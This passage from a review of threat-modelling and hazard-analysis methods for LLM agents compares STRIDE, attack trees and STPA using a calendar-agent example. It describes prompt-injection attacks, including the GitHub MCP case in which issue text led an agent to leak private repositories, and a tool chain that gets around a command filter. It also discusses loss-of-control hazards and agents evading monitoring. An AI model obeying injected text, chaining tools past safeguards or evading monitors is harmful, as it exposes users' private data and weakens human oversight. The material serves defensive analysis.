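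He also relays a stricter rule from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from somebody should have only that person's privileges. Applied literally, this rule would stop the calendar agent from moving the user's meetings once it had read an invitation from someone else, and most people's calendars contain such invitations.

### Which letter is prompt injection?

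Published analyses classify prompt injection in different ways. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* counts it as tampering when a model treats untrusted text in its input as an instruction. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) also calls it tampering when injected text misdirects an agent's reasoning, but calls it elevation of privilege when an attacker gets the agent to take an unauthorised action. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE to a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, and classifies most of the threats as tampering or information disclosure.

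The disagreement is understandable because one attack on the calendar agent can involve three of the letters. The stranger tampers with what the agent reads, gains the use of a tool, and receives private information. Hernan and colleagues tell analysts not to worry much about which label a threat gets, and that seems right for a single project. But it means we learn very little from comparing the number of "tampering" threats in two studies.

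It also means that prompt injection already fit within the original checklist. But an analyst asking in 2006 how someone might tamper with a process would probably not have thought of a sentence in a calendar entry. The letter reminds the analyst to ask about tampering, but the analyst still has to know that ordinary text can work as a command.

### What the AI extensions change

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six letters and gives each a new meaning for AI systems. (Mauri and Damiani used the same name for a different method in 2021.) Tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and denial of service becomes exhaustion of computing resources. Elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", which means getting a model to ignore its safety training and includes prompt injection.

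The new definitions suit an analyst who is worried about the model itself, but they fit the calendar agent less well. Information disclosure, for instance, becomes model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data by querying the model repeatedly. The medical appointment was in the calendar, not the training data, and the agent read it just before writing to Bob. An analyst who replaced the old definitions with the new ones would lose the row where this disclosure might have appeared, so it's safer to use both.

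Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also have the analyst mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the data flows, but they give no rule for where these belong or what should happen at them. They tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They identified the emails as a route for prompt injection and rated the risk at 20 out of 25. The testers tried 50 adversarial prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 15% after the team stripped markup from retrieved documents and put the emails inside labelled tags.

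This is one sandbox test of a chatbot that was already running, so it cannot show that the method works before a system is built. It also provides little evidence about tools. In the paper's example, an email contains an instruction to make a customer an administrator, and the chatbot replies that it has done so. The paper describes no tool that would have let the chatbot do this, and the testers judged success from the text of the responses.

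*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in what the agent remembers or reads), reasoning subversion and unsafe tool invocation. Unsafe tool invocation is the most useful addition for the calendar agent, because it makes the analyst ask when the agent should not call `update_event` or `send_email`. Analysts ask a similar question in the third step of STPA.

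ASTRIDE is also software that reads a diagram of a system and lists threats. Bandara and colleagues trained several image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams with the threats labelled, then had another language model merge their answers. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in an example diagram. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation, as one would expect of a model trained on diagrams labelled with such threats. The evaluation consists of training curves and examples like this one, with no count of how many threats the software found or missed.

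Shostack, who co-wrote the 2006 article, prefers to leave STRIDE as it is. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, says that ordinary data-flow diagrams can already represent language models and that STRIDE should still cover the whole system. For the parts that contain a model, he adds eight prompts:

- prompt injection
- hallucination
- anthropomorphization
- non-explainability
- training issues
- over-reliance on the model
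- missing security engineering
- biases

Several of these need no attacker. In his accompanying questions, Shostack also asks whether the team controls what data the model can access and where that information can be disclosed. For the calendar agent, this leads almost directly to the medical appointment. Shostack reports no test of how well analysts do with the prompts, and the choice of checklist seems to matter. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three other AI-specific methods to one company's system and got different threats from each.

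### Attack trees

STRIDE lists threats separately, so the analyst may not see how they combine. An attack tree shows the combinations. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and divides it into subgoals until the final steps, called leaves, are concrete enough to assess. An OR joins subgoals when any one of them is enough, and an AND joins them when the attacker needs them all.

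His example is a safe. An attacker can open it by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting it open, or arranging for someone to install it badly. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which works only if the attacker is listening AND the owner says the combination aloud.

Once the analyst has given each leaf a value, simple rules determine the value of every node above, up to the root. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any of its branches is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node takes the sum. The analyst can then test a defence on paper. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe the owner for $20,000. If a pay rise increases the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the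 safe rises only to $60,000, because a different attack is now the cheapest.

### An example with invented numbers

Schneier mentions that the values can also be probabilities. Suppose an attacker wants to obtain details of the user's private appointments. The tree has two branches, and **every number in it is invented**:

- **Goal (OR):** an outsider obtains private appointment details
  - **Use the agent (AND)**
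    - The agent reads a malicious invitation: 0.5
    - The agent obeys it, having read it: 0.1
    - The agent sends the details to an outside address, having obeyed: 1.0
  - **Use a stolen account:** 0.01

For an AND, we multiply the probabilities, so the branch that uses the agent succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.05. For an OR, we subtract the probability that every branch fails from 1. If the branches are independent, they all fail with probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so the attacker reaches the goal with probability 1 − 0.9405 = 0.0595. Adding 0.05 and 0.01 would give slightly too much, because it double-counts the cases in which both attacks succeed.

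If the team blocked all email to outside addresses, the third step would be impossible and the branch's probability would drop to zero. Only the stolen account would remain, so the probability of the goal would be 0.01. If the team instead halved the chance that the model obeys, from 0.1 to 0.05, the probability of the goal would be 1 − 0.975 × 0.99, or about 0.035. On these numbers, blocking the email is the better defence, although the agent could no longer notify outside attendees about a change.

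The figure of 0.01 is reliable only if the list of leaves is complete. `update_event` can change an event's description, which guests may be able to read. If a malicious invitation got the agent to copy private details into an event the attacker can see, the attacker would get them without any email being sent. Schneier admits that an analyst may always forget an attack, and recommends asking other people to add to the tree.

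### Are the attempts independent?

Assuming independence makes little difference when combining these two branches, because the chance that at least one succeeds is between 0.05 and 0.06 however they are related. Multiplying within the first branch does not require independence, because each probability already assumes that the previous step has happened.

If an attacker sends 20 invitations and each has an independent 0.05 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. But the 0.1 might describe our uncertainty about whether a certain wording works on this model, rather than an independent chance on each attempt. If a wording that works once always works, sending the same invitation 20 times succeeds with a probability of only about 0.10. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure could do considerably better.

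The same issue arises across customers. Suppose 1,000 people use the agent and each receives the same invitation. If the attempts are independent, the number who lose their details will probably be near 50. If everything depends on whether the wording works on the shared model, there is a nine in ten chance that nobody is affected and a one in ten chance that about 500 people are. The average is about 50 in both cases, so a single probability at the root of the tree does not distinguish them.

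Hernan and colleagues point out that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random can be a serious problem if an attacker can create the conditions that trigger it. Before anyone has chosen a model, there is also no good basis for giving a step in the attack tree a probability of 0.1 rather than 0.01 or 0.5. Even without probabilities, the tree is useful for seeing which defences would block which branches.

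Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use scores instead of probabilities. They studied a healthcare assistant that calls outside tools. They first identified threats with a data-flow diagram and STRIDE, then used those threats to build attack trees for three attacker goals. They add an ordered AND for steps that must happen in sequence, and attach defences to the steps they hinder. Each leaf gets an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard, based on factors such as the attack's complexity and the access it requires. This avoids invented probabilities, but the standard relies on catalogued software flaws, so Nagaraja and Bahsi have to make their own assumptions about language-model attacks that have no catalogue entry.

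### The disclosure that needs no attacker

The calendar agent's original failure involved no attacker, so the tree above has no leaf for it. The defence that looked best on the invented numbers would not have helped, because Bob's address is inside the company.

One remedy is to change the root of the tree. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of these diagrams, describes a family of methods that start from a "feared event" and work out its causes, which need not involve an attacker's goal. If the feared event is "an email reveals private details to someone who should not have them", the result is essentially a fault tree. An attack can be one branch and the accident another. The accident branch joins four conditions with AND, so removing any one of them prevents the accident: a private event clashes with a meeting, `list_events` returns its title, the agent puts the title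 in the notice, and nothing stops the email.

STRIDE can include the accident if the analyst reads its categories broadly. Microsoft's documentation for its threat modelling tool defines tampering as malicious, but it defines information disclosure simply as exposing information to people who are not supposed to have it. The agent's email to Bob fits that definition. However, according to Microsoft's design-review guidance, a well-written threat describes the "threat actor" who exploits the weakness, and the accident involves no such actor.

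The usual remedies can also mislead the analyst. Asked about information disclosure in an outgoing email, most security engineers would first think of interception and encrypt the connection. The question would then look settled, although encryption protects the diagnosis only in transit and does not keep it from Bob. Microsoft's blog post says that threat modelling for AI must cover accidents without malicious intent, but its examples are mainly about users who trust the system too much or use it for the wrong purpose. The calendar user did neither, unless expecting the agent to be discreet counts as too much trust.

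### The three methods compared

| Method | What it asks | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Which commands could lead to a loss if a controller gives, withholds or mistimes them? | Losses, hazards and a diagram of who controls what | Harm to people nobody listed as stakeholders, and attacks that nobody on the team knows about |
| Data-flow diagram with STRIDE | How could someone abuse each process, store, flow or outside party? | A diagram of the data, with trust boundaries in the right places | Accidents, omissions and threats that arise only when parts interact |
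| Attack tree | How could an attacker reach this goal? | A named goal, knowledge of attackers and, for calculations, values for the leaves | Accidents, goals nobody named and routes nobody thought of |

The entry about interacting parts matters most for agents. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that STRIDE, when applied to a test system for monitoring power grids, was effective for single components but liable to miss threats that come only from interactions between them. Hernan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that even if an analyst shows that every part is immune to a threat, the parts may not be immune once connected. An attack tree can join a read call and an email call under an AND node, but only after somebody has thought of the goal that the two calls serve together.

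## Can unsafe chains of tool calls be found in the design?

Some unsafe chains of tool calls can be found in the design. An analyst can work out from a list of tools which ones bring private data in and which ones can send data out, and then decide which routes between them to allow. This finds leaks like the calendar agent's disclosure before anyone has built the agent. It works less well for other kinds of harm, and hardly at all for tools that can do almost anything, such as a command line.

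### Safe tools, harmful combination

A demonstration on GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in public or private repositories, shows the problem. GitHub offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the widely used standard for connecting models to tools. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes what happened when the company's researchers connected an agent to an account with one public repository and several private ones. The data moved in three steps:

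1. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues (problem reports) in the public repository. Anyone can write an issue there, so an attacker's text entered the model's input.
2. The agent followed that text and read the user's private repositories.
3. The agent opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository and put what it had read into it.

Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration.

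No tool malfunctioned, and a programmer might well want an agent to do each of these three things. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by correcting its server alone. In a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison lists three conditions for such an attack: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The calendar agent meets all three, but its accidental disclosure needed only the first and third.

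*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 10,121 MCP servers for flaws, including flaws that need several tools. In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deleting files, and another that writes files. An attacker who can call both can write the forbidden command into a file and then have the first tool run that file. On isolated machines, the researchers tested 20 reported chains from a sample of 100 servers and reproduced 19. Running only the last tool of each chain reproduced none of the 19 effects.

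It is unclear what share of flaws involve chains. Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 flaws in the same sample, of which 19 (15%) were chains. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 open-source agent applications and found that 302 of 365 confirmed flaws (83%) needed more than one tool. The two programs searched different software in different ways, so neither percentage is a good estimate for agents in general.

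### Why listing every chain fails

The obvious approach is to list every possible chain and mark the harmful ones. With *n* tools, there are *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + *n*⁴ chains of up to four calls, since each call can use any tool, including one already used. The calendar agent's three tools allow 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 chains, which an analyst could review in two hours at one minute each.

Thirty tools allow 30 + 900 + 27,000 + 810,000 = 837,930 chains of up to four calls, which would take about seven working years to check at the same pace. Allowing a fifth call would add 24.3 million chains.

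A computer can produce such a list almost instantly, but the list would not show which chains are harmful. The calendar agent uses the chain `list_events`, `update_event`, `send_email` for its normal job, and it used the same chain when it disclosed the medical appointment. The difference was in the text of the email. If the analyst adds the contents of each call to the list, the number of cases has no practical limit.

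### Labels make the task smaller

In information-flow control, developers label data by who may have it, and software stops it from moving anywhere its label doesn't allow. To apply this to a design, the analyst marks each tool that returns private data as a source and each tool that can carry data to outsiders as an outward channel.

Suppose that five of the thirty tools are sources and four others are outward channels. For each of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, the analyst decides whether data from the source may ever leave through the channel. Because the label stays with the data, each decision applies however many calls come in between. Of the 837,930 chains, 89,260 contain a source followed at some point by an outward channel, and the 20 decisions cover all of them. In the remaining chains, the agent either never reads from a private source or never uses an outward channel afterwards.

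The calendar agent has one source, `list_events`, and two outward channels. `update_event` counts as a channel because guests may be able to read a description it has changed. At least one of the two source-channel pairs appears in 64 of the agent's 120 chains. Banning all 64 would block the agent's normal job, so the rule has to depend on which data moves as well as which tools the agent has already used.

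In the GitHub case, the source is a private repository and the channel is a pull request in a public one. An analyst could have written down this pair without knowing the attacker's text, and a rule against it would apply equally to an accidental leak. This judgement is made in hindsight and shows only that the method could have listed the leak. Because the same tool can read both public and private repositories, the label has to belong to the repository, not the tool.

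Invariant Labs proposed a simpler rule, without labels, that lets an agent access only one repository per session. This would have prevented the leak, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two public repositories. GitHub (2025) later added a narrower measure that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access credentials. The scan could catch a leaked password but would miss a leaked salary, because a salary is not a credential.

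Software can help find the pairs. The program built by Zha and colleagues asks a language model, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could feed or enable the second. A server with 22 tools has 462 pairs. At this stage the model receives only the tools' names and short summaries of what they do. A design could also supply this information, although the program derives the summaries from code. The program then joins the pairs into chains of up to four tools and examines the code again. It does not look for chains that span servers.

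The researchers judged about 98% of the program's links between tools to be correct, but the program missed some chains. When they switched off some of its filters, they confirmed eight more, so with all its filters on, the program had found 19 of at least 27. But the wider search produced 519 reports instead of 150, and only about a third of the 519 were real.

### From safety requirements to rules

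Doshi and colleagues propose to derive the rules from a hazard analysis. They start with two requirements that their adapted version of STPA produced for the calendar agent. The agent must keep private information out of notification emails, and it must notify attendees promptly. A model may interpret such sentences in different ways, so they rewrite each as a rule that software could check.

The first becomes an information-flow rule. All details of an event are private from people not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. Every call to `send_email` must leave out whatever is private from the recipient. The user can confirm or change what counts as private.

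This rule covers the medical appointment without anyone having to judge its title. The user is the only attendee, so the details are private to Bob whether the title is "STD treatment" or "Dr Lee, 12 pm".

The clause about derived information is harder to apply. The agent chose 3 pm because the user's other events left that hour free, so the new time is derived from private events. On a strict reading, the agent could not tell Bob when the meeting is. Doshi and colleagues recognise the general problem that everything a tool returns can influence what the model writes later. One remedy they mention is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

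The second requirement becomes an ordering rule that the agent must follow each `update_event` directly with one `send_email` to every attendee. This would cover the case where the agent moves the meeting and never tells Bob, but it is harder to enforce than a ban. Software that intercepts tool calls can block any other call until the emails have gone out. If the agent stops before sending them, there is no call to block, so the software would have to send the emails itself or alert someone.

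Doshi and colleagues then sort the rules into four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Software refuses the action | Private event details may not go into an email |
| Require | The action must happen | Each attendee gets one email after an update |
| Allow | The action goes ahead without a question to the user | The first notice to each attendee after an update |
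| Confirm | The user decides | Whether an email may include private information |

Developers can choose how strict to be, up to the cautious policy of blocking `send_email` after `list_events`. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict, and the ordering rule requires an email after every update. If a team adopted both rules, the agent could never resolve a conflict. Developers therefore also need to check the rules in combination.

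Software can enforce these rules only if it has labels to work with. MCP offers a few optional hints about what a tool does and advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues would require at least three labels:

- **Capability:** whether the tool can read, write or execute.
- **Confidentiality:** whether the data is sensitive.
- **Trust:** whether the tool's output is verified or could come from anyone.

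A label could also have the value "unsure", which would prompt a question to the user. With these labels, a team could fill in most of its table of sources and channels from the tools' own declarations. The researchers think a company can probably rely on labels for tools it built itself, but that tools from an open market would need something more, such as certification.

### What the Alloy model checked

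To test whether the idea is feasible, Doshi and colleagues described a small system in Alloy, a logic-based language whose analyser searches for cases that violate a stated property. The model contains execution steps, tools, and messages labelled for confidentiality and integrity. The researchers defined each hazard as a condition, such as `private_leak`, which is true if private data reaches a tool that should not have it.

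The analyser tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that put private data in an external email when there were no rules, but found none once the rules and confirmation steps were in place. Harmless sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants.

A computer can therefore search the chains once somebody has defined the harm precisely. The result applies only to a small model and to sequences within the length limit, and the researchers did not test a deployed system. The messages in the model also come with labels, whereas in a real agent it is hard to work out which private data has influenced an email. The leaks unsurprisingly disappeared, since the rules forbid almost exactly what `private_leak` describes. The more informative result is that the agent could still do useful work.

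### What others have built since January 2026

Doshi and colleagues planned to build a policy engine next, a separate program that checks each tool call against the rules before the call runs. According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (November 2026), a deployed engine, studies with developers and an evaluation on real workflows were still future work.

Other groups have built parts of the idea. *Sapien* (2026) describes a working engine that checks every call, but a language model writes new rules for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The rules could easily omit a hazard that appears in neither.

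*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines the labels of all the tools an agent requests before any of them runs. The session takes on the sensitivity of its most sensitive tool, and the software rejects the whole set if it contains a forbidden combination. This comes close to the design-stage check that Doshi and colleagues had in mind, because the decision depends only on the labels. A second stage tracks the data the agent actually reads.

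*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) shows how such tracking can fail. Its system checks labels when data passes through a special transfer function, but an agent that has read the full text can copy it into an ordinary call without its label. The researchers could close this route by giving the agent a reference to the data instead of the text, but only if the agent had no other way to obtain the text.

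### Harm that involves no forbidden flow

A table of sources and channels covers only where data may go, so it misses an agent that loses files by deleting a folder before backing it up, which leaks no data. A rule about the order of calls could prevent this, but someone has to think of the rule first. Thirty tools form 870 ordered pairs of different tools, and the labels do not show for which pairs the order matters.

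Quantity is another gap. An agent could annoy each attendee with five hundred notices instead of one, even though every email follows the same permitted route. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company rule that refunds above $50 need approval. An agent could pay the same customer ten refunds of $40 and still comply with this rule. To prevent that, the software would have to keep a running total.

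The agent can also act on the wrong target. Wang and colleagues include incidents such as deleting the wrong database in this category. Deleting the wrong database uses the same tool, with the same labels, as deleting the right one, and only the database name differs. The remedy is to check the details of the call. For instance, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the software can verify that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking.

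Such checks may matter more than rules about chains, at least for narrow agents. Hong, She and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Doshi's, examined 126 requirements for agents in customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. They judged that software could enforce 93 of them. Only five of those 93 needed a rule about ordering or information flow, and most could be enforced by checking a single call.

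This doesn't show that harmful chains are rare, because many of the requirements came from the written policies of existing agent tests, and the people who write such policies may overlook chains too. All five chain rules were in the medical set, the only one for which the researchers had used an automated form of STPA. But that set also included requirements that a language model had written without STPA, so the chain rules may not have come from STPA.

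Some label conflicts appear only when three tools are combined. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one tool may run only in network zones A or B, a second only in B or C, and a third only in A or C. Any two of these tools share a zone, but no zone allows all three. Their software therefore checks the full set of tools, not just the pairs.

### Tools that can do almost anything

A shell, which runs typed commands, would correctly get the capability label "execute", but that label carries little information. An agent can read a private file and send it to a website with a single shell command, so the shell is both a source and an outward channel. The analyst can add the pair "shell to shell" to the table, but the only way to block it is to remove the shell or restrict what it can reach.

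Schneider and colleagues label the shell in their catalogue as an internal-only tool that handles the most sensitive data. That label is accurate only if something else blocks the shell's internet access. Otherwise the agent could read and send a file in one call, which a check on combinations of tools would not catch. *ActPlane* (2026) addresses this by enforcing rules in the operating system, on the grounds that checks on tool calls miss many violations of ordering and data-flow policies.

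Browser tools cause a similar difficulty. In another chain that Zha and colleagues reproduced, the agent opens an attacker's website, clicks a button that asks for a file, and uploads a private file from the user's computer. Uploading is an ordinary browser action, and its safety depends on which page is open. The company behind the tool first replied that the problem was outside its security scope, then changed how the tool handles file uploads about two weeks later.

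### Wrong labels and new tools

The analysis also depends on correct labels, and one wrong label can be enough to let private data out. In *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, Karunanithi (2026) calculates that if each of *M* private sources independently has a probability *p* of a wrong label that lets its data out, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. For the five sources in the thirty-tool example and an error rate of 8%, this is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. In Karunanithi's simulated catalogues, where 30% of the tools are private sources, the share of catalogues with an open route rises from 22% with 10 tools to 99% with 200, even though the rules still block 92% of individual attacks.

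Real mistakes are correlated, because somebody who misunderstands one label tends to misunderstand others. When Karunanithi had fifteen language models write labels, the errors clustered by model. With that much clustering, a 200-tool catalogue with the same 8% error rate would have about a 35% chance of containing an open route. On 114 real tools, the models' labels blocked 89% of attacks, but nine of the fifteen models left at least one route open.

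Most of the fifteen models were small. The three strongest made no overly permissive choices in 57 decisions when they received the organisation's policy, compared with 27 when they saw only the tools' descriptions. A good model seems able to label tools well if somebody has decided what should stay private, and a hazard analysis can provide that decision.

A correct label can also become wrong later. If a team adds a new outward channel to the thirty-tool agent, it has only five more pairs to rule on, but someone has to notice the addition. MCP makes it easy to add tools, and a user may do so long after the analysis. An update can also change what an existing tool does while its label stays the same. Schneider and colleagues therefore treat labelling as continuous work. They would have each tool's developers write its policy, but a central security team would set minimum standards because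 developers have an incentive to be permissive. Even a label written in good faith does not help against a malicious tool that secretly keeps data from one call and sends it out in the next, as Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*.

### Narrow agents and what they cost

These limits are the main argument for narrow agents. Doshi and colleagues think precise safety requirements are easier to state for an agent that only reschedules meetings than for one with an open-ended job. A review of 80 safety and security tests for agents by Hong, She and colleagues offers some support. Only five of the tests included checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five were for agents with a fixed job, although 55 of the 80 tests were for general-purpose agents.

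A narrow agent is less useful, and Doshi and colleagues accept reduced autonomy in exchange for a guarantee. How much a team gives up depends on the rules. In the catalogue of Schneider and colleagues, 32 tools share 16 policies. The default mode rejects 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of groups of three, while a looser mode rejects 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures count all possible combinations, many of which nobody would need, so they do not measure lost work. But neither mode permits the email policy alongside any of the other fifteen, so an agent that reads a calendar and sends emails could not run.

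Schneider and colleagues argue for strict rules because a team can notice and correct a wrongly blocked task but cannot undo a leak. They also suggest splitting a long workflow into smaller chains, each approved separately. For the calendar agent, one part could read all the events and choose a new time. Ordinary software could then pass only that time and Bob's address to a second part, which would write the email without ever receiving the title of the medical appointment.

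## What have published applications to machine learning and agent systems found?

Researchers have applied hazard analysis to machine-learning systems since at least 2021, and to agents more recently. These analyses typically produce a long list of plausible hazards, including some that the analysts say they would otherwise have missed. None of the studies below reports comparing its list with later failures, so they give little evidence of how well the methods predict failures.

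### Early work

Most early work was on models rather than agents. In 2021, Rismani and Moon used engineering risk analysis to study how AI systems fail socially. In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues proposed a hazard analysis framework for language models that write code. In 2023, Rismani and a larger group applied safety-engineering methods to the development of text-to-image models.

Hong and colleagues reviewed this literature in February 2025. They report that FMEA and STPA revealed a wide range of hazards but required more time and paperwork than a fast-moving software team could easily manage. In interviews, practitioners said they would also need incentives and support from their managers. Outside fields such as self-driving cars, most of the papers discussed how someone might apply hazard analysis but did not apply it.

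### A hiking app analysed with GPT-4o

Hong and colleagues wanted to show that a language model could do much of the work. Their hiking app, based on an existing one called AllTrails, is a chat assistant that fetches trail data from an outside service and has few safeguards beyond its instructions. The three researchers did the analysis themselves with help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model suggested stakeholders, losses and hazards, and the researchers decided which to pursue. Finding hazards for all 145 losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

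In the later steps, the researchers found 10 to 15 possible safeguards per hazard, but they took only three of their 50 merged hazards further: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data. They then examined a single command, in which data scientists switch to another version of the model or change its instructions. This could go wrong if, for example, the data scientists trust the new version and don't check how it works with the outside service.

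This narrow part of the analysis produced the most convincing result. In the first design, an operator watched the app's performance on a dashboard. The researchers realised that nothing ensured the operator would check the dashboard regularly, notice a problem, or keep paying attention after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false alerts, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

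The value of the list of 50 hazards is harder to judge. One entry is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which under Leveson and Thomas's rules is a missing solution, not a hazard. As evidence that the analysis worked, the researchers say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without it, but they report no outside review of the list. The assistant they used as a model was already public, so its users' complaints could have provided at least a partial check.

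### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) carried out the most detailed of these analyses of an agent, studying a coding agent that can change the AI company's own software. They define loss of control as a situation in which the staff can no longer limit, audit, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They reconstructed a generic company from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models and the relevant laws, because they had no inside access to such a company. They assumed that the company logs and monitors what its agents do, that a person normally reviews code before it goes into use, and that at least some agents run in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. They therefore looked for risks that remain despite these reasonable safeguards.

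The researchers used STPA and two related methods. In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts check an early description of how an organisation intends to run a system for missing controllers, unassigned responsibilities and poor coordination. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they treat everyday activities as linked functions and consider how normal variation in several of them could combine to cause harm, even if none fails.

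For STECA, the researchers turned the public documents into a 21-row model and found about 50 gaps. The documents describe technical safeguards in some detail, and most of the gaps involving these safeguards concern whether they are sufficient. For example, monitoring that takes 30 minutes may be too slow for an agent that can make many changes in that time.

The documents are vaguer about who makes decisions. They don't specify who maintains the access policy, assesses catastrophic risks, pauses or restricts an agent, or reports incidents. They describe four kinds of technical safeguard, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the rules these safeguards enforce. They specify who may expand an agent's deployment but not who may reduce it.

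These are all gaps in what companies publish. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company may well have somebody in charge of such a task without saying so. In a second pass, they compared the requirements from STECA with evidence such as operational research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative disclosures, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. This is the closest any check in these studies comes to comparing an analysis with the real world, but it can only show whether a company has a safeguard, not whether harm follows when the safeguard is missing.

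The STPA part lists six losses and eight hazards. It concentrates on two losses, those of proprietary information and of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. Its three controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. One hazard is that safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. A related unsafe control action is that the safety team shuts down an agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team might have recognised the problem but had to wait for approval, or the warning might have been stuck in a queue. In either case everybody did their job, and the delay came from how the company had organised the work.

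FRAM produced four patterns in which safeguards could weaken during ordinary work:

- Over several months, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never find anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but together they loosen every control at once.
- The company upgrades the model while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the code and tests, so its habits, including bad ones, become the standard for judging new code.
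- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to confirm what the agent says it did instead of judging the code independently.

The FRAM diagram also shows a timing problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that examines an agent's session after it has ended, so the monitor's warning may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code.

The researchers discarded some other patterns. One, in which an agent smuggled out data through side effects of its work, was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards. Another was an ordinary software quality problem. Reporting these patterns is useful because it shows readers that the researchers could reject ideas through the analysis.

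FRAM is an imperfect fit for this task. It requires analysts to observe how people really work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how the work should go. It assumes nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it cannot cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. It also assumes that technology behaves consistently, an assumption the researchers had to drop for a language model.

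As Carlucci and colleagues argue, tests of the model alone could not have revealed the gaps in responsibility. But an experienced auditor might have noticed several of the same problems without a formal method, and the study includes no comparison with such an audit. It is also hard to tell how much the methods themselves contributed, because a language model proposed the loss scenarios for STPA and suggested patterns for FRAM.

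The researchers describe the results as candidate hazards and do not rank them, because ranking would need incident histories and other data that only the companies have. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards occurs in practice. One of their main worries at the start was that public documents would contain too little information for the three methods, but they found enough for all three.

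### A general list of ways to lose control

Barrett and colleagues had approached the same subject more abstractly in December 2025. They used STAMP's broad sense of loss of control, which covers both the calendar agent's indiscreet email and a powerful AI that escapes from its developer, to build a set of prompts for analysts. The prompts cover each part of the control loop: the controller's decision rule, its process model, the process it controls, and the sensors, actuators and delays in between. For each part, the analyst considers which characteristics of AI could make control fail. In effect, the prompts help analysts generate ideas about AI for the fourth step of STPA.

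The worked example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. The people who wrote the example also helped write the prompts, so it shows how to use them but not whether an outsider would find more hazards with them than without. Fillingham, one of the authors, also worked on the coding-agent study, so the two are not fully independent.

Barrett and colleagues limit their framework to a simple control loop in normal operation. They do not fully address systems with several agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems without a single controller. They also leave out alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. They say it is an open question whether the framework would work for an AI far more capable than people.

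### Three threat-modelling methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (July 2026) had access to a real system at a small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them. Its data-flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers analysed only the processes that use a language model. They count three such processes in one place and four in another. A workflow service coordinates the steps, so the models probably have less freedom to decide what happens next than the calendar agent does.

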